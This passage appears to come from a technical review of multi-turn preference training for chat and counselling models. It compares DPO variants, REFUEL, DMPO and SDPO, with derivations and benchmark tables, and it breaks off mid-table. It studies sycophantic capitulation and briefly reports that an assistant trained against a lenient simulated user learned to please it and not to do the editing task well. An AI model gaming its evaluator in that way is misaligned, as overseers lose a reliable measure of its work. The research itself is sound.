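Li and colleagues tried to fill this gap for reward models rather than DPO. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro play both user and assistant for up to five further turns. In the rejected branch, they altered each user message before the assistant saw it, so that the reply suited the original message less well. They trained one reward model on about 73,000 ordinary pairs and another on the same pairs plus 31,000 of the new ones. They then used each reward model to choose among candidate replies at every turn of a three-turn conversation, and Gemini 1.5 Pro preferred the conversations produced with the second model. Since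 Gemini also wrote the extra pairs, the second reward model may partly have learned Gemini's preferences.

*Olmo 3* describes adding multi-turn preference data to make its chat model better at interaction, and those pairs also differ only in the last turn. Even so, *TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) describes open training recipes, including Olmo 3's, as mostly single-turn.

### Covariate shift

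In most turn-level pairs, the model being trained did not write the conversation history. EngGPT2's histories come from its SFT data, and larger teacher models generated much of that data. DPO then trains the model to prefer better replies to those histories.

In use, the model writes the first reply, and the user responds to that reply instead of the teacher's. By the second reply, the history may already look unlike those in the training data. For example, if the model lectured in its first reply, the user may be annoyed. If the teacher never lectured, the training data has no users annoyed by a lecture, so the model hasn't been trained to recover from one. Its next reply is then more likely to go wrong too, which takes the conversation further from the training data. This mismatch between the histories in training and in use is called covariate shift.

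Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, work out a limit on its size. They compare the trained policy, π, with the policy that wrote the training conversations, π_data. Let ε_t measure how much their choices of reply differ at turn t, and let Δ_t measure how much their histories differ by then. Histories at the next turn can differ only because the earlier histories or the latest replies did, so

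$$\Delta_{t+1}\le\Delta_t+\varepsilon_t$$

Adding this up over a conversation of H turns, numbered from 0, gives

$$|J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\text{data}})|\le R_{\max}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}(H-t)\,\varepsilon_t$$

J is a policy's expected total reward, and R_max is the largest reward possible in one turn. A difference in the first reply counts H times because it can affect the reward in all H turns, while a difference in the last reply counts once. If ε is the same at every turn, the sum is ε × H(H+1)/2, or 10ε for four turns and 36ε for eight. The limit grows roughly with the square of the number of turns.

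The theorem limits how much better or worse the trained policy can be than the policy that generated the data. It shows that fixed histories become less informative as conversations get longer, but only experiments can show whether replies get worse.

Even when both replies in a pair are on-policy, meaning they were sampled from the model being trained, the conversation history before them can still be off-policy.

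### REFUEL

Gao and colleagues designed REFUEL (from "regressing the relative future") to deal with covariate shift. The method builds each training example in four steps.

1. The current model talks to a simulated user until a randomly chosen turn h. The history at that point is s_h.
2. The model writes two different replies to the same history, y_h and y′_h.
3. The model and the simulated user continue both conversations to the end.
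4. A reward model scores each complete conversation, and the difference between the two scores becomes the training target.

The history comes from the model itself, and each reply gets credit for what follows it. A reply that sounds good but leads the conversation into a dead end should score badly. One continuation is a noisy guide to a reply's value, because the user might have responded differently. But the noise averages out over many examples, and fitting by least squares, as REFUEL does, recovers the average. For one example the loss is

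$$\Big(\frac{1}{\eta}\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y_h\mid s_h)}{\pi_t(y_h\mid s_h)}-\log\frac{\pi(y'_h\mid s_h)}{\pi_t(y'_h\mid s_h)}\Big]-\big[r(s_{H+1})-r(s'_{H+1})\big]\Big)^2$$

Here π is the policy in training, π_t is the policy that produced the current round of conversations, and r is the reward model's score for a finished conversation, s_{H+1} or s′_{H+1}. The first part has the same form as DPO's margin, with 1/η in place of beta. One difference, as *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) notes, is that DPO keeps a fixed reference model, whereas REFUEL measures changes from the current policy, π_t.

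REFUEL's target also reflects how much better one reply is than the other, which DPO's labels don't record. If two replies lead to equally good conversations, the target is zero and training doesn't favour either one. With η at 100, the value Gao and colleagues used in the first round, a reward difference of 0.02 gives a target difference of 2 between the two log-ratios. Meeting that target makes the better reply about seven times as likely relative to the other as it was before.

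The main experiment used conversations of up to five turns to train Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The opening messages came from UltraInteract, a set of reasoning problems. The larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct played the user. Its prompt contained the dialogue so far, with instructions to pretend to be the user and write a one-sentence justification followed by the next question. The experiment had two rounds, each of which consisted of collecting conversations and then training on them.

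The REFUEL paper compares its method with four versions of DPO. The first three train only the last reply. The first takes both the history and the replies from an existing dataset, the second keeps the dataset's histories but samples new replies from the model, and the third has the model produce the histories as well. The fourth starts from the dataset's histories but can train any turn, and it chooses between replies by the score at the end of the conversation. GPT-4 compared each trained model's dialogues with those of the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 500 test prompts. The table gives the percentage of wins at each turn.

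| Method | Histories from | Turn trained | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, dataset replies | Dataset | Last | 51.2 | 46.8 | 42.6 | 41.4 | 46.8 |
| DPO, new replies | Dataset | Last | 56.2 | 51.0 | 51.6 | 50.6 | 48.8 |
| DPO, new replies | Dataset | Any | 57.4 | 54.6 | 51.6 | 50.8 | 49.2 |
| DPO, new replies | Current model | Last | 56.8 | 52.2 | 53.0 | 54.0 | 52.4 |
| REFUEL, round 2 | Current model | Any | 55.2 | 53.4 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 58.6 |

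All three versions of DPO with dataset histories fell below a 50% win rate by the fifth turn, so GPT-4 preferred the untrained model at that point. DPO on the model's own histories stayed above 50%, and REFUEL did better at the later turns than at the first. Covariate shift would produce this pattern.

However, the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. With 500 prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so several of the gaps between DPO versions could be due to chance. The training sets also differed in conversation length. Only about 3% of the conversations had five turns when the histories came from the dataset and the replies were new, compared with 20% when the model produced the histories. Training on more long conversations could explain part of the gain.

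The loss matters too. Gao and colleagues tested REBEL, a single-turn method with the same squared loss as REFUEL, on the last turn of the model's own conversations. REBEL reached 57.8% at the fifth turn, almost level with REFUEL, but averaged less over all five turns (54.2% against 56.6%). The simulated user only asks further questions, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when a person resists or objects.

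### Later tests of training in conversation

The REFUEL experiments date from 2024, and both the model and the judge are now several generations old. Wang and colleagues' 2026 comparison is more recent, though it didn't test REFUEL. They trained Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model, to tutor a simulated student in mathematics and to help a simulated user edit a document.

On the tutoring task, the untrained model reached the right final answer 82.3% of the time. DPO on fixed conversations, a reproduction of the earlier method CollabLLM, did not change this. Reinforcement learning on fixed histories raised it to 85.0%, and doing so in live conversation with a simulated user raised it to 89.3%. The two reinforcement learning results are the fairest test of covariate shift, because DPO differs from the other methods in more than its histories. They differ by 4.3 points over three runs, and the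 live runs had a standard deviation of 3.4.

On the editing task, live training lowered the BLEU score, which measures how closely the wording of the final document matches a target, from 32.2 for the untrained model to 26.1. Wang and colleagues blame the simulated user, an ordinary chat model that accepted poor edits and sometimes gave away the answer, so the assistant learned to please it. When they first trained the simulated user on example conversations, the editing score rose to 34.6 and tutoring accuracy to 91.5%. Those conversations came from a larger language model playing the user, although Wang and colleagues present this step as matching human behaviour.

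The quality of the simulated user would matter at least as much for capitulation and sycophantic agreement. A simulated client who stops resisting after one reply can't teach a counselling model to cope with someone who keeps resisting, and a simulated user who accepts every answer never challenges a correct one.

One way to reduce the mismatch with less compute than running a simulated user throughout training is to collect new conversations partway through. *DRIFT* (2026) reports an experiment in which a 3-billion-parameter model trained for 100 steps, produced a new set of attempts at correcting its own answers, and then trained for another 100. It averaged 61.2% over several benchmarks, compared with 60.5% after 200 steps on a single set of attempts. The gain is small and comes from a method other than DPO.

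Another option is to learn from logs of real use. REFUEL needs two continuations from the same point in a conversation, and a developer can't return a real user to that point to get the second. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, need only one. They deploy a model, log a batch of conversations, and train a second model to predict the eventual outcome from a history and a reply. That prediction serves as the reward for ordinary single-turn training, and the cycle repeats. The method came first in five of six negotiation games, with another language model playing the users. The baselines didn't include DPO or REFUEL, so the result doesn't show how much DPO loses by using fixed histories.

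### TurnWise: how much do multi-turn pairs help?

A model can do badly in long conversations simply because it does badly at the task. Graf and colleagues built a benchmark, TurnWiseEval, to separate this from difficulty with multi-turn conversation itself. They took prompts from AlpacaEval, a standard test of single-turn chat, and put related requests before them to make conversations of up to eight user messages. The last message is the original prompt, which makes sense alone. GPT-4 wrote the earlier assistant replies, so every model tested gets the same history and writes only the final reply.

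The benchmark uses GPT-4.1 as a judge and gives two scores. The absolute score is how often the model's final reply beats GPT-4's reply to the same prompt without history. The self-comparison score is how often the final reply beats the model's own reply to that prompt without history. A self-comparison score of 50% means the earlier conversation made no difference overall, and a lower score means it made the replies worse. The released Olmo 3 7B chat model scored 38.9%. OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat scored 40.2%, so the weakness isn't limited to small open models.

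Graf and colleagues then created training conversations in two ways. In the first, GPT-4.1 wrote either paraphrases of an existing prompt, as if from a dissatisfied user, or related questions. They placed these before the original prompt as earlier user messages. In the second, called self-talk, a language model played the user, who could amend an instruction, ask for clarification or build on an answer. For DPO they used delta learning, taking chosen replies from GPT-4.1 or Qwen3-32B and rejected ones from GPT-3.5 Turbo or Qwen3-0.6B. All runs started from the SFT version of Olmo 3 7B.

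| Training | Absolute | Self-comparison | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, original | 10.0 | 30.1 | 81.3 | 66.7 |
| SFT + 10,000 (first method) | 24.1 | 42.9 | 76.7 | 61.4 |
| SFT + 20,000 (both methods) | 22.2 | 42.7 | 75.6 | 62.7 |
| DPO, single-turn pairs only | 37.4 | 35.0 | 82.6 | 68.0 |
| DPO + 10,000 (first method) | 39.1 | 41.2 | 81.5 | 68.3 |
| DPO + 20,000 (both methods) | 43.4 | 44.2 | 82.8 | 68.0 |

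Adding 20,000 multi-turn conversations to the DPO data raised the self-comparison score from 35.0 to 44.2. Adding 10,000 gave about two-thirds of that gain, even though the new conversations can make up less than 5% of the preference mix. A score below 50 means the model still wrote better replies without a history than with one.

DPO achieved this with almost no loss of single-turn ability. Scores on IFEval and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, changed by about a point at most. SFT on 10,000 conversations raised the self-comparison score more, by 12.8 points, but lowered IFEval by 4.6 points and MMLU by 5.3.

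Graf and colleagues suggest that SFT suffers more because it depends on the absolute quality of the replies it imitates, while DPO depends on the difference between two replies. The data mix could be another reason. In the DPO runs, they added the new conversations to Olmo 3's large preference mix. In the SFT runs, they continued training a finished SFT model, apparently on the new conversations alone. Training on a small, narrow dataset is more likely to damage other abilities when no other data is mixed in.

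Because GPT-4 wrote the benchmark's histories, the scores don't include the effects of a model's own earlier mistakes, which are the source of covariate shift. The last message also makes sense on its own, so a model can score well without remembering any earlier instruction. The benchmark mainly tests whether a history distracts the model or lowers the quality of its answers.

An average win rate also can't show what happened to any one behaviour. The rejected replies in these pairs have whatever faults a weaker model has, and the judge gives one overall verdict without naming a fault. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of a test's conversations contain a user's objection to a correct answer. If the win rate fell from 35% to 10% on those conversations and rose from 35% to 46% on the rest, the average would still rise to 44.2%. A developer would need a separate test of replies to objections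 to notice the fall, such as the tests for sycophantic agreement that other researchers have run on Olmo 3.

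## Pairs that differ over several turns or a whole conversation

Some conversational faults show up only across several replies. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DynSess*, describe a role-playing model that ends every message to a distressed user with a follow-up question. Asking "Did something happen?" once shows interest, but asking something similar ten times, whatever the user answers, is formulaic. Zhang and colleagues had a language model judge conversations both turn by turn and as whole sessions. On interactive ability, the session scores ranked pairs of models in the same order as human annotators 83% of the time, compared with 20% for the turn scores. Although the test covered only five models and eight characters, the gap is large.

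Developers can train against such a fault by putting more than one reply on each side of a pair. A session-level pair compares a whole good conversation with a whole bad one, and a segment-level pair compares stretches of a few turns. *DynSess* uses ten-turn segments that continue the same history, and rejects the one the session judge scored lower. The rejected segment therefore needn't contain any single identifiable mistake.

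### Why the normalising term no longer cancels

DPO's derivation starts from the best policy for a given reward r and a given beta:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The normaliser Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute it, because it is a sum over every possible reply. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\big[\log Z(x)+\log\pi^*(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

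The two replies in a turn-level pair have the same context, so the Z(x) term is the same for both and cancels in the margin.

In a comparison over several turns, let s_t be the history before the model's reply a_t. Applying the formula at every turn leaves a term β log Z(s_t) for each turn. Once the two conversations diverge, their histories differ, so these terms no longer match. One conversation may also have more terms than the other.

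A simple way around this is to treat the whole conversation as one long answer to the opening message. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) does this for reasoning tasks with several steps, so the normaliser depends only on the opening query and cancels. The probabilities of the other party's messages cancel too, because they are the same under the policy and the reference model. This leaves DPO's usual margin, summed over turns:

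$$m=\beta\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T_w-1}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^w_t\mid s^w_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^w_t\mid s^w_t)}-\sum_{t=0}^{T_l-1}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^l_t\mid s^l_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a^l_t\mid s^l_t)}\Big]$$

T_w and T_l are the numbers of model replies in the chosen and rejected conversations.

The flaw in this shortcut is that the best distribution over whole conversations would also make favourable user messages more likely, and the model doesn't control what the user writes. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) works backwards from the last turn to find what the shortcut omits. The reward of a conversation τ with T replies is

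$$R(\tau)=\beta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}+V(s_0)+\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\Big(V(s_t)-\mathbb{E}\big[V(s_t)\mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1}\big]\Big)$$

V(s), the value of a history s, is the reward that the best policy can expect from that point on, minus the penalty for drifting from the reference model. V(s_0) cancels because both conversations start from s_0. The last sum measures how much better the other party's messages turned out than expected. It is zero when the model writes code and reads the output, because the code determines the output.

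A person's answers are less predictable. If a client happens to be more receptive in the chosen conversation, the loss credits the counsellor for it. On this derivation, the obstacle is this unpredictability, and the two conversations can differ in length.

### DMPO: limiting which histories the model reaches

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, take a different route, in which length does matter. Their method, DMPO, replaces the usual penalty on drift with a penalty on the occupancy measure, d^π(s, a). This is how often a policy reaches history s and gives reply a there, with each later turn discounted by a further factor γ between 0 and 1. The aim is to favour replies that lead the model back to familiar histories after a mistake. The best occupancy measure is

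$$d^*(s,a)=\frac{1}{Z}\,d_{\text{ref}}(s,a)\,e^{\,r(s,a)/\beta}$$

Because d is a single distribution over all combinations of history and reply, there is only one Z, and the reward of every turn contains the same constant, β log Z. But a six-turn conversation has more of these constants than a four-turn one, so they still don't cancel. Shi and colleagues therefore divide each conversation's discounted reward by the sum of its discounts, which leaves one constant on each side.

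The occupancy of a late turn depends on all the replies that led to it, so early replies enter the calculation more often. In the final loss, each log-ratio has the weight

$$\phi(t,T)=\frac{\gamma^t\,(1-\gamma^{T-t})}{1-\gamma^T}$$

With four replies and γ at 0.9, the weights are 1, 0.71, 0.45 and 0.21. With γ at 0.5, they are 1, 0.47, 0.20 and 0.07, so a counsellor who gives way in the third reply would receive a fifth as much correction for it as for a fault in the first.

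Ma, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *SDPO*, object to two steps in this derivation. They argue that the occupancy measure already contains γ^t, so discounting the rewards again when adding them up counts the discount twice. Their corrected formula adds the rewards without a discount:

$$P(\tau^w\succ\tau^l)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{T_w-1}r(s^w_t,a^w_t)-\sum_{t=0}^{T_l-1}r(s^l_t,a^l_t)\Big)$$

This correction is open to dispute. The γ^t inside the occupancy measure cancels in the ratio d/d_ref, and the average reward under a discounted occupancy measure is proportional to the expected discounted sum. DMPO's version is therefore coherent if later turns should count for less. But a judge who reads a finished counselling session has no obvious reason to discount its ending, and the undiscounted sum is the better model for such judgements. Ma and colleagues' appendix also omits the leading γ^t from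 DMPO's weight, which makes the discount look much milder than it is.

Their other objection, that dividing by length lacks a proof, is harder to answer. The division means that conversations are compared by average reward instead of total reward, which can change their ranking. Four turns worth 1 each have a higher total than two turns worth 1.5 each, but a lower average. Shi and colleagues themselves call DMPO a good approximation, because every history contains all the earlier ones and the ideal occupancy measure may be unreachable.

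Shi and colleagues tested DMPO on simulated shopping, school science experiments and household chores, not on dialogue. Experts supplied the chosen trajectories (complete records of an attempt), and the model after SFT supplied the rejected ones. Some rejected trajectories contained repeated actions or meaningless words, and the researchers also tested DMPO with these trajectories removed. With Llama-2-7B, this cleaning improved results on shopping and familiar science tasks more than changing the loss from DPO to DMPO did. In shopping, changing the loss on the uncleaned data raised the average reward from 0.641 to 0.666, and cleaning the data raised it further to 0.701. On familiar science tasks, the same two changes raised the reward from 0.601 to 0.619 and then to 0.724.

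### Harmless replies in a losing conversation

Suppose the woman who wants to drink less gets two good replies, then one that gives in to her, then a sensible plan for her next evening out. Another conversation from the same opening goes better, so the first becomes the rejected side of a session-level pair. The gradient of the summed margin has the same form as for a single pair of replies, but with one term for each reply in the two conversations. It doesn't single out the third reply, so training pushes down all four replies in the rejected conversation with the same weight.

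Part of this damage averages out. Good opening replies occur in both chosen and rejected conversations, so across many pairs the upward and downward pushes on their probability roughly balance. This averaging helps the fourth reply less, because it follows a capitulation. If conversations with a capitulation are usually rejected, sensible recoveries will mostly be on the rejected side, and the model could learn to recover less often.

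A pair can also lose much of its training signal because the harmless replies become less likely. Suppose beta is 0.1 and the log-probabilities of the three harmless replies fall by 20 in total, while nothing else changes. The margin rises from 0 to 2 and the pair's weight in training drops from 0.5 to 0.12, although the capitulating reply is as likely as before.

The argument for accepting this drawback is that some faults look good when they happen. A judge who reads only the third reply may find it warm and respectful, but the harm appears two turns later, when the client has stopped talking about change. *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation* (2026) makes the same point about helpful moves, such as an early clarifying question whose benefit shows only several turns later. It also notes that comparing whole dialogues doesn't reveal which decision helped. Working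 out how much each reply contributed to the outcome is called credit assignment. *RTPO* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning for agents, explains that final scores are a poor basis for credit assignment because, once two conversations have reached different states, their scores mix the effect of the current reply with the effects of everything before and after it.

### SDPO: restarting from the faulty turn

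Ma and colleagues designed their own method, segment-level direct preference optimisation (SDPO), to keep the consequences and discard most of the harmless turns. They developed it on SOTOPIA, a benchmark in which two agents with private goals act out a social situation. A judge model scores each agent from 0 to 10 on how far it achieved its goal, and from −5 to 5 on what happened to the relationship.

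1. The model talks to a copy of itself or to GPT-4o. Any conversation in which it scores below 7 for its goal is a candidate for the rejected side.
2. GPT-4o picks out the faulty turn, meaning one that mattered for the goal and could have been better.
3. The model restarts from just before that turn and produces five new conversations. The best one supplies the chosen side if it beats the original. Otherwise Ma and colleagues discard the case.
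4. GPT-4o selects the part of the new conversation that made the difference. The rejected side is a stretch of the same length from the original, starting at the faulty turn.

When the two segments are equally long, the constants with Z cancel without DMPO's division by length. The resulting loss adds up the log-ratios in each segment with equal weights. These weights follow from the derivation in *Building Math Agents* if one ignores the luck term. They don't strictly follow from the occupancy argument, because expanding the occupancy measures as Shi and colleagues do would count the first of two replies twice.

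The conference version of *SDPO* gives an example in which Isabelle wants to persuade Amara to go camping, but Amara would rather stay in the city. In the rejected conversation, Isabelle's second message keeps pressing for camping and suggests a nearby site. Amara proposes a hotel instead, and Isabelle agrees at once. GPT-4o identifies Isabelle's pressing as the mistake. In the chosen conversation, Isabelle accepts a day in the park and suggests one easy night of camping later, and Amara becomes curious.

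In a turn-level pair cut at the faulty message, the rejected response would contain only Isabelle's unconvincing push. The segment runs for three messages, two of them hers, so it also includes her giving up the goal. Comparing the longer stretch therefore adds something close to capitulation to the rejected class.

Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 1,019 such pairs. The baselines include ETO, an earlier method that applies the summed DPO loss to whole sessions. ETO and DMPO used the same losing conversations as SDPO, but their chosen conversations started again from the first turn. The averages in the table combine goal and relationship scores from conversations with three partners.

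| Training | Goal, with a copy of itself | Goal, with GPT-4o | Average, all tasks | Average, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 7.81 | 7.53 | 5.16 | 3.86 |
| More SFT, on SDPO's chosen sessions | 7.76 | 7.65 | 5.17 | 3.86 |
| DPO, faulty turn only | 7.95 | 7.80 | 5.34 | 4.23 |
| ETO, whole sessions | 8.29 | 8.02 | 5.45 | 4.20 |
| DMPO, whole sessions | 8.28 | 8.00 | 5.43 | 4.11 |
| SDPO, segments | 8.56 | 8.13 | 5.63 | 4.44 |

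Imitating the chosen sessions brought almost no improvement, so most of the gain comes from the contrast with the rejected sessions. Training on whole sessions worked better than training on single turns across the full set of tasks, but not on the hard ones. Ma and colleagues also tracked probabilities during training and found that DPO on the faulty turn barely changed the model's preference between the chosen and rejected replies in later turns.

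Segment length also affected the goal score in conversations with a copy of the model. Fixed segments of three messages gave 8.40, segments of five gave 8.34, and keeping everything after the faulty turn gave 8.19. Letting GPT-4o choose the length gave 8.56, though 89% of the segments it chose had three messages. Each figure comes from a single test, so the gap between 8.40 and 8.56 may be partly noise.

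When the rejected segment was longer than the chosen one (three messages against one, or five against three), the model collapsed and could no longer hold a conversation. When the chosen segment was longer, the model still worked, but less well than with segments of equal length. Ma and colleagues attribute this to the uncancelled Z. Another possible cause is that a longer rejected side rewards the model for making all its replies less likely. For example, with one chosen reply, two rejected replies and a beta of 0.1, lowering every reply's log-probability by 2 raises the margin by 0.2, although the model has learned nothing about quality.

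SDPO depends on finding the faulty turn, which is a matter of opinion in social conversation. Three of the authors checked GPT-4o's choices in 40 pairs and, on average, judged about 27 correct, 11 ambiguous and 2 wrong. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that a rejected segment can include turns without errors or leave out some faulty ones.

Gong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Communication-Efficient Social Intelligence in Language Agents*, tested SDPO on a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, with a different judge. SFT followed by SDPO reached a goal score of 5.28 and a relationship score of 1.49, compared with 4.84 and 0.48 for SFT on a teacher model's conversations. The SDPO model also used about 50% more tokens per conversation (436 against 293). The two models had different SFT data, so SDPO may not account for the whole difference. Gong and colleagues' own method reached a higher goal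 score, 5.61, with 281 tokens.

### Playpen: dialogue pairs against turn pairs

SDPO's results favour comparisons longer than one turn, but results from a study of word games slightly favour single-turn comparisons. In *PLAYPEN*, Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 models on games such as Taboo, in which one player describes a word without using certain other words. They collected transcripts from many models, used the successful games for SFT, and then tried two kinds of DPO.

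The dialogue version has 10,123 pairs, each made up of a successful game and one with the same starting position that ended in defeat or broke off. The rejected side therefore includes every move of a failed game, even the good ones. The turn version has about 86,000 pairs, each made up of one move from a successful game and a worse alternative after the same history. Horst and colleagues treat every move in a successful game as good, including any mistakes that the players later repaired, so a chosen move may itself be a mistake.

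The table gives each model's score, which is the percentage of games played to the end within the rules multiplied by the quality of play in those games.

| Training | 8B, games in training | 8B, new games | 70B, games in training | 70B, new games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4 | 24.6 | 37.2 | 47.4 |
| SFT | 40.1 | 22.5 | 53.6 | 54.4 |
| SFT, then DPO on dialogues | 32.3 | 19.5 | 36.9 | 45.5 |
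| SFT, then DPO on turns | 33.3 | 21.0 | 38.7 | 50.7 |

Turn pairs did a little better in every column, but there were more than eight times as many of them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pair length. Both kinds of DPO also undid part of what SFT had achieved. In the 70B model, dialogue pairs raised the quality of play in valid games from 65.7 to 70.4, but the share of valid games fell from 82% to 52%. The rejected games included ones that broke off, yet the model finished fewer games after training against them. Horst and colleagues suggest that the 70B model overfitted after SFT, and they suspect that likelihood displacement caused the 8B model's losses on new games.

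### Using the future only to choose the pair

A developer can also estimate the consequences of each reply separately by simulating what follows it. This avoids rejecting a whole conversation because of one reply, but the estimates are noisy. If a reply leads to success half the time, five simulated continuations give a success rate with a standard error of 22 percentage points, which is too large to reliably detect a small difference between two replies.

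Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Solving the Granularity Mismatch*, compared the approaches on shopping, household and database tasks. With a 7-billion-parameter model, ETO, which compares whole trajectories, averaged 63.5, and a method that builds a pair at every step averaged 63.8, a difference within the variation between runs. Combining both with comparisons of short groups of actions raised the average to 67.3. Part of that gain came from presenting easier groups first. The advantage of intermediate lengths agrees with SDPO's results.

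Baruch, Butman and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Tree Optimization*, keep the turn-level pair and use simulation only to decide which reply to reject. They worked on motivational interviewing, the counselling style in Chen and colleagues' study, with Llama-2-7B as the counsellor and GPT-3.5 as patients who smoke or are obese. At each turn, the counsellor model writes several replies and the simulation continues each one for five more messages. GPT-3.5 then scores every branch. The replies that began the best and worst branches become the chosen and rejected replies if the branches' scores differ by at least 0.1. The conversation continues from the chosen reply. After each batch of conversations, DPO updates the counsellor and the process starts again, for seven rounds.

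Both replies come from the current model and share a history, so the normaliser cancels as in ordinary DPO. The simulated turns affect the label but don't enter the loss, so training doesn't make harmless later replies less likely. The labels still depend partly on chance, because each reply gets only one continuation, as in REFUEL.

The average score rose from 3.45 for the untrained model to 3.78 in the best round without look-ahead and 3.98 in the best round with it. The difference between the two trained models was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). Of the two questionnaires used for the score, only the one on working alliance (the bond between therapist and client) showed a significant advantage for look-ahead, at 3.78 against 3.59 (p = 0.03).

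The method's choice of rejected responses depends on those questionnaires. The working alliance questionnaire has 17 items, such as whether the therapist seemed to understand the patient, avoided judging them and made them feel close. The satisfaction questionnaire has five, including whether the chat helped with motivation. Each questionnaire makes up half of the final score, so motivation counts for a tenth of it. A counsellor who tells a smoker that there is no need to quit could do well on most of the other items, even after five more messages. Such scoring would tend to put lectures on the rejected side more often than capitulation.

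## An experiment that changes only which failure is rejected

Chen and colleagues built datasets that draw their chosen replies from the same pool but differ in how the rejected replies fail. In one dataset every rejected reply lectures the client, and in another every rejected reply gives in. They trained the same models on each dataset and had a separate model judge whether the new replies were better or worse than the old ones at keeping the goal in view and respecting the client.

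### The contexts and the two scales

The conversations come from AnnoMI, a public collection of 133 transcribed motivational interviewing sessions with expert labels. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026) points out that these are staged demonstrations from training videos, 110 of good practice and 23 of bad, and not real treatment. Chen and colleagues looked for sustain talk, the counsellors' term for a client's arguments for not changing. They cut each session just after such a message, so that the model has to write the next reply. This gave 452 contexts with 4 to 12 turns of history, which they split into 298 for training, 12 for development and 142 for testing, with no topic in more than one group.

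Each score on the two scales has its own description.

| Score | Goal persistence | Relational attunement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Abandons the goal | Argues, warns or gives orders |
| 1 | Drifts, with no link to the goal | Offers generic empathy that misses the client's point |
| 2 | Keeps the subject of change alive | Reflects the client's position accurately |
| 3 | Also opens a next step | Reflects the feeling beneath it, or affirms the client's freedom to choose |

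A language model scored 4,909 candidate replies on these scales. At first, two language-model judges often disagreed about whether a reply kept the subject of change in the conversation, with a Cohen's kappa of only 0.33 (0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). Kappa rose to 0.60 after Chen and colleagues told the judge to give a persistence score of 2 or more only if it could quote the words that kept the subject there.

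### Building the datasets

A chosen reply has to score at least 2 on both scales. Some chosen replies are real therapists' words from the good sessions, and a strong language model wrote others from a list of motivational interviewing principles. The rejected replies come from the scripted failures and from samples of the model being trained. For Qwen3-8B, one dataset has 499 pairs that reject capitulation and another has 527 that reject confrontation. Other datasets mix the two. The replies in a pair differ in length by no more than 15%, so the model can't easily reduce the loss by writing longer or shorter replies.

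Three unrelated families of models did the writing, the labelling and the final evaluation, so no model graded its own work. The choice of labeller seems to matter little, since the results hardly changed when Chen and colleagues relabelled the Qwen3-8B data with a labeller from another family and trained again.

For the evaluation, a trained model and its untrained version each replied to the 142 test contexts. The judge saw both replies in random order and picked the one that better maintained the session's goal. In a separate comparison, it picked the one that better respected the client's autonomy. The win-rate is the share of comparisons that the trained model won, with a tie counting as half, so 0.50 means no difference. The researchers used comparisons because the scales left little room for improvement, with the untrained Qwen3-8B already averaging 2.92 out of 3 for persistence.

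### How the models fail before training

Chen and colleagues first sampled replies to sustain talk from three small open models to see how each model tended to fail. The table gives the percentage of replies of each kind.

| Model | Good | Capitulating | Confronting | Neither attuned nor persistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 51.5 | 8.5 | 34.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.6 | 3.4 | 60.4 | 5.5 |
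| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.7 | 7.2 | 24.3 | 13.7 |

All three models confront much more often than they capitulate. The sampling used a high temperature, which makes output more varied and brings out more failures. In the test, the models always took the most likely next token, and 85% of the untrained Qwen3-8B's replies were good.

Other studies describe models that move to solutions too soon. *A Computational Framework for Behavioral Assessment of LLM Therapists* (2024) found that when clients shared negative emotions, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 turned to problem-solving more often than average human therapists, as low-quality human therapists also do. In *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (Fonseca, Rodríguez-Carvajal and Calvo, 2026), four widely used models advised simulated people who had just learned of a relative's dementia. All four talked more than the person they were advising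 and offered solutions before exploring the situation.

Not all models show this pattern, so a developer can't assume that a new model has the profile in the table. Yang, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026), in *MIThinker*, gave two untuned models a short description of motivational interviewing and counted how many of their replies were consistent with it. The share was 57.2% for Llama3-70B and 84.3% for GPT-4o, compared with 82.4% in high-quality human sessions. Qin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clients Stop Following*, found nearly the opposite of confrontation. When simulated clients resisted, general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4 moved towards explaining psychological facts and asking questions, which Qin and colleagues regard as avoiding the resistance. Their categories don't map neatly onto the two scales, since unrequested facts could count as a mild lecture.

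### Results on Qwen3-8B

DPO with confrontational replies as the rejected responses made Qwen3-8B more attuned and less persistent than its untrained version. Using capitulating replies as the rejected responses had no clear effect on attunement or persistence. The table also includes two comparisons without DPO: SFT on the chosen replies alone, and an untrained model with an extra sentence in its prompt.

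| Version of Qwen3-8B | Runs | Persistence | Attunement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all rejected replies capitulate | 1 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| DPO, a quarter confront | 1 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| DPO, half confront | 1 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
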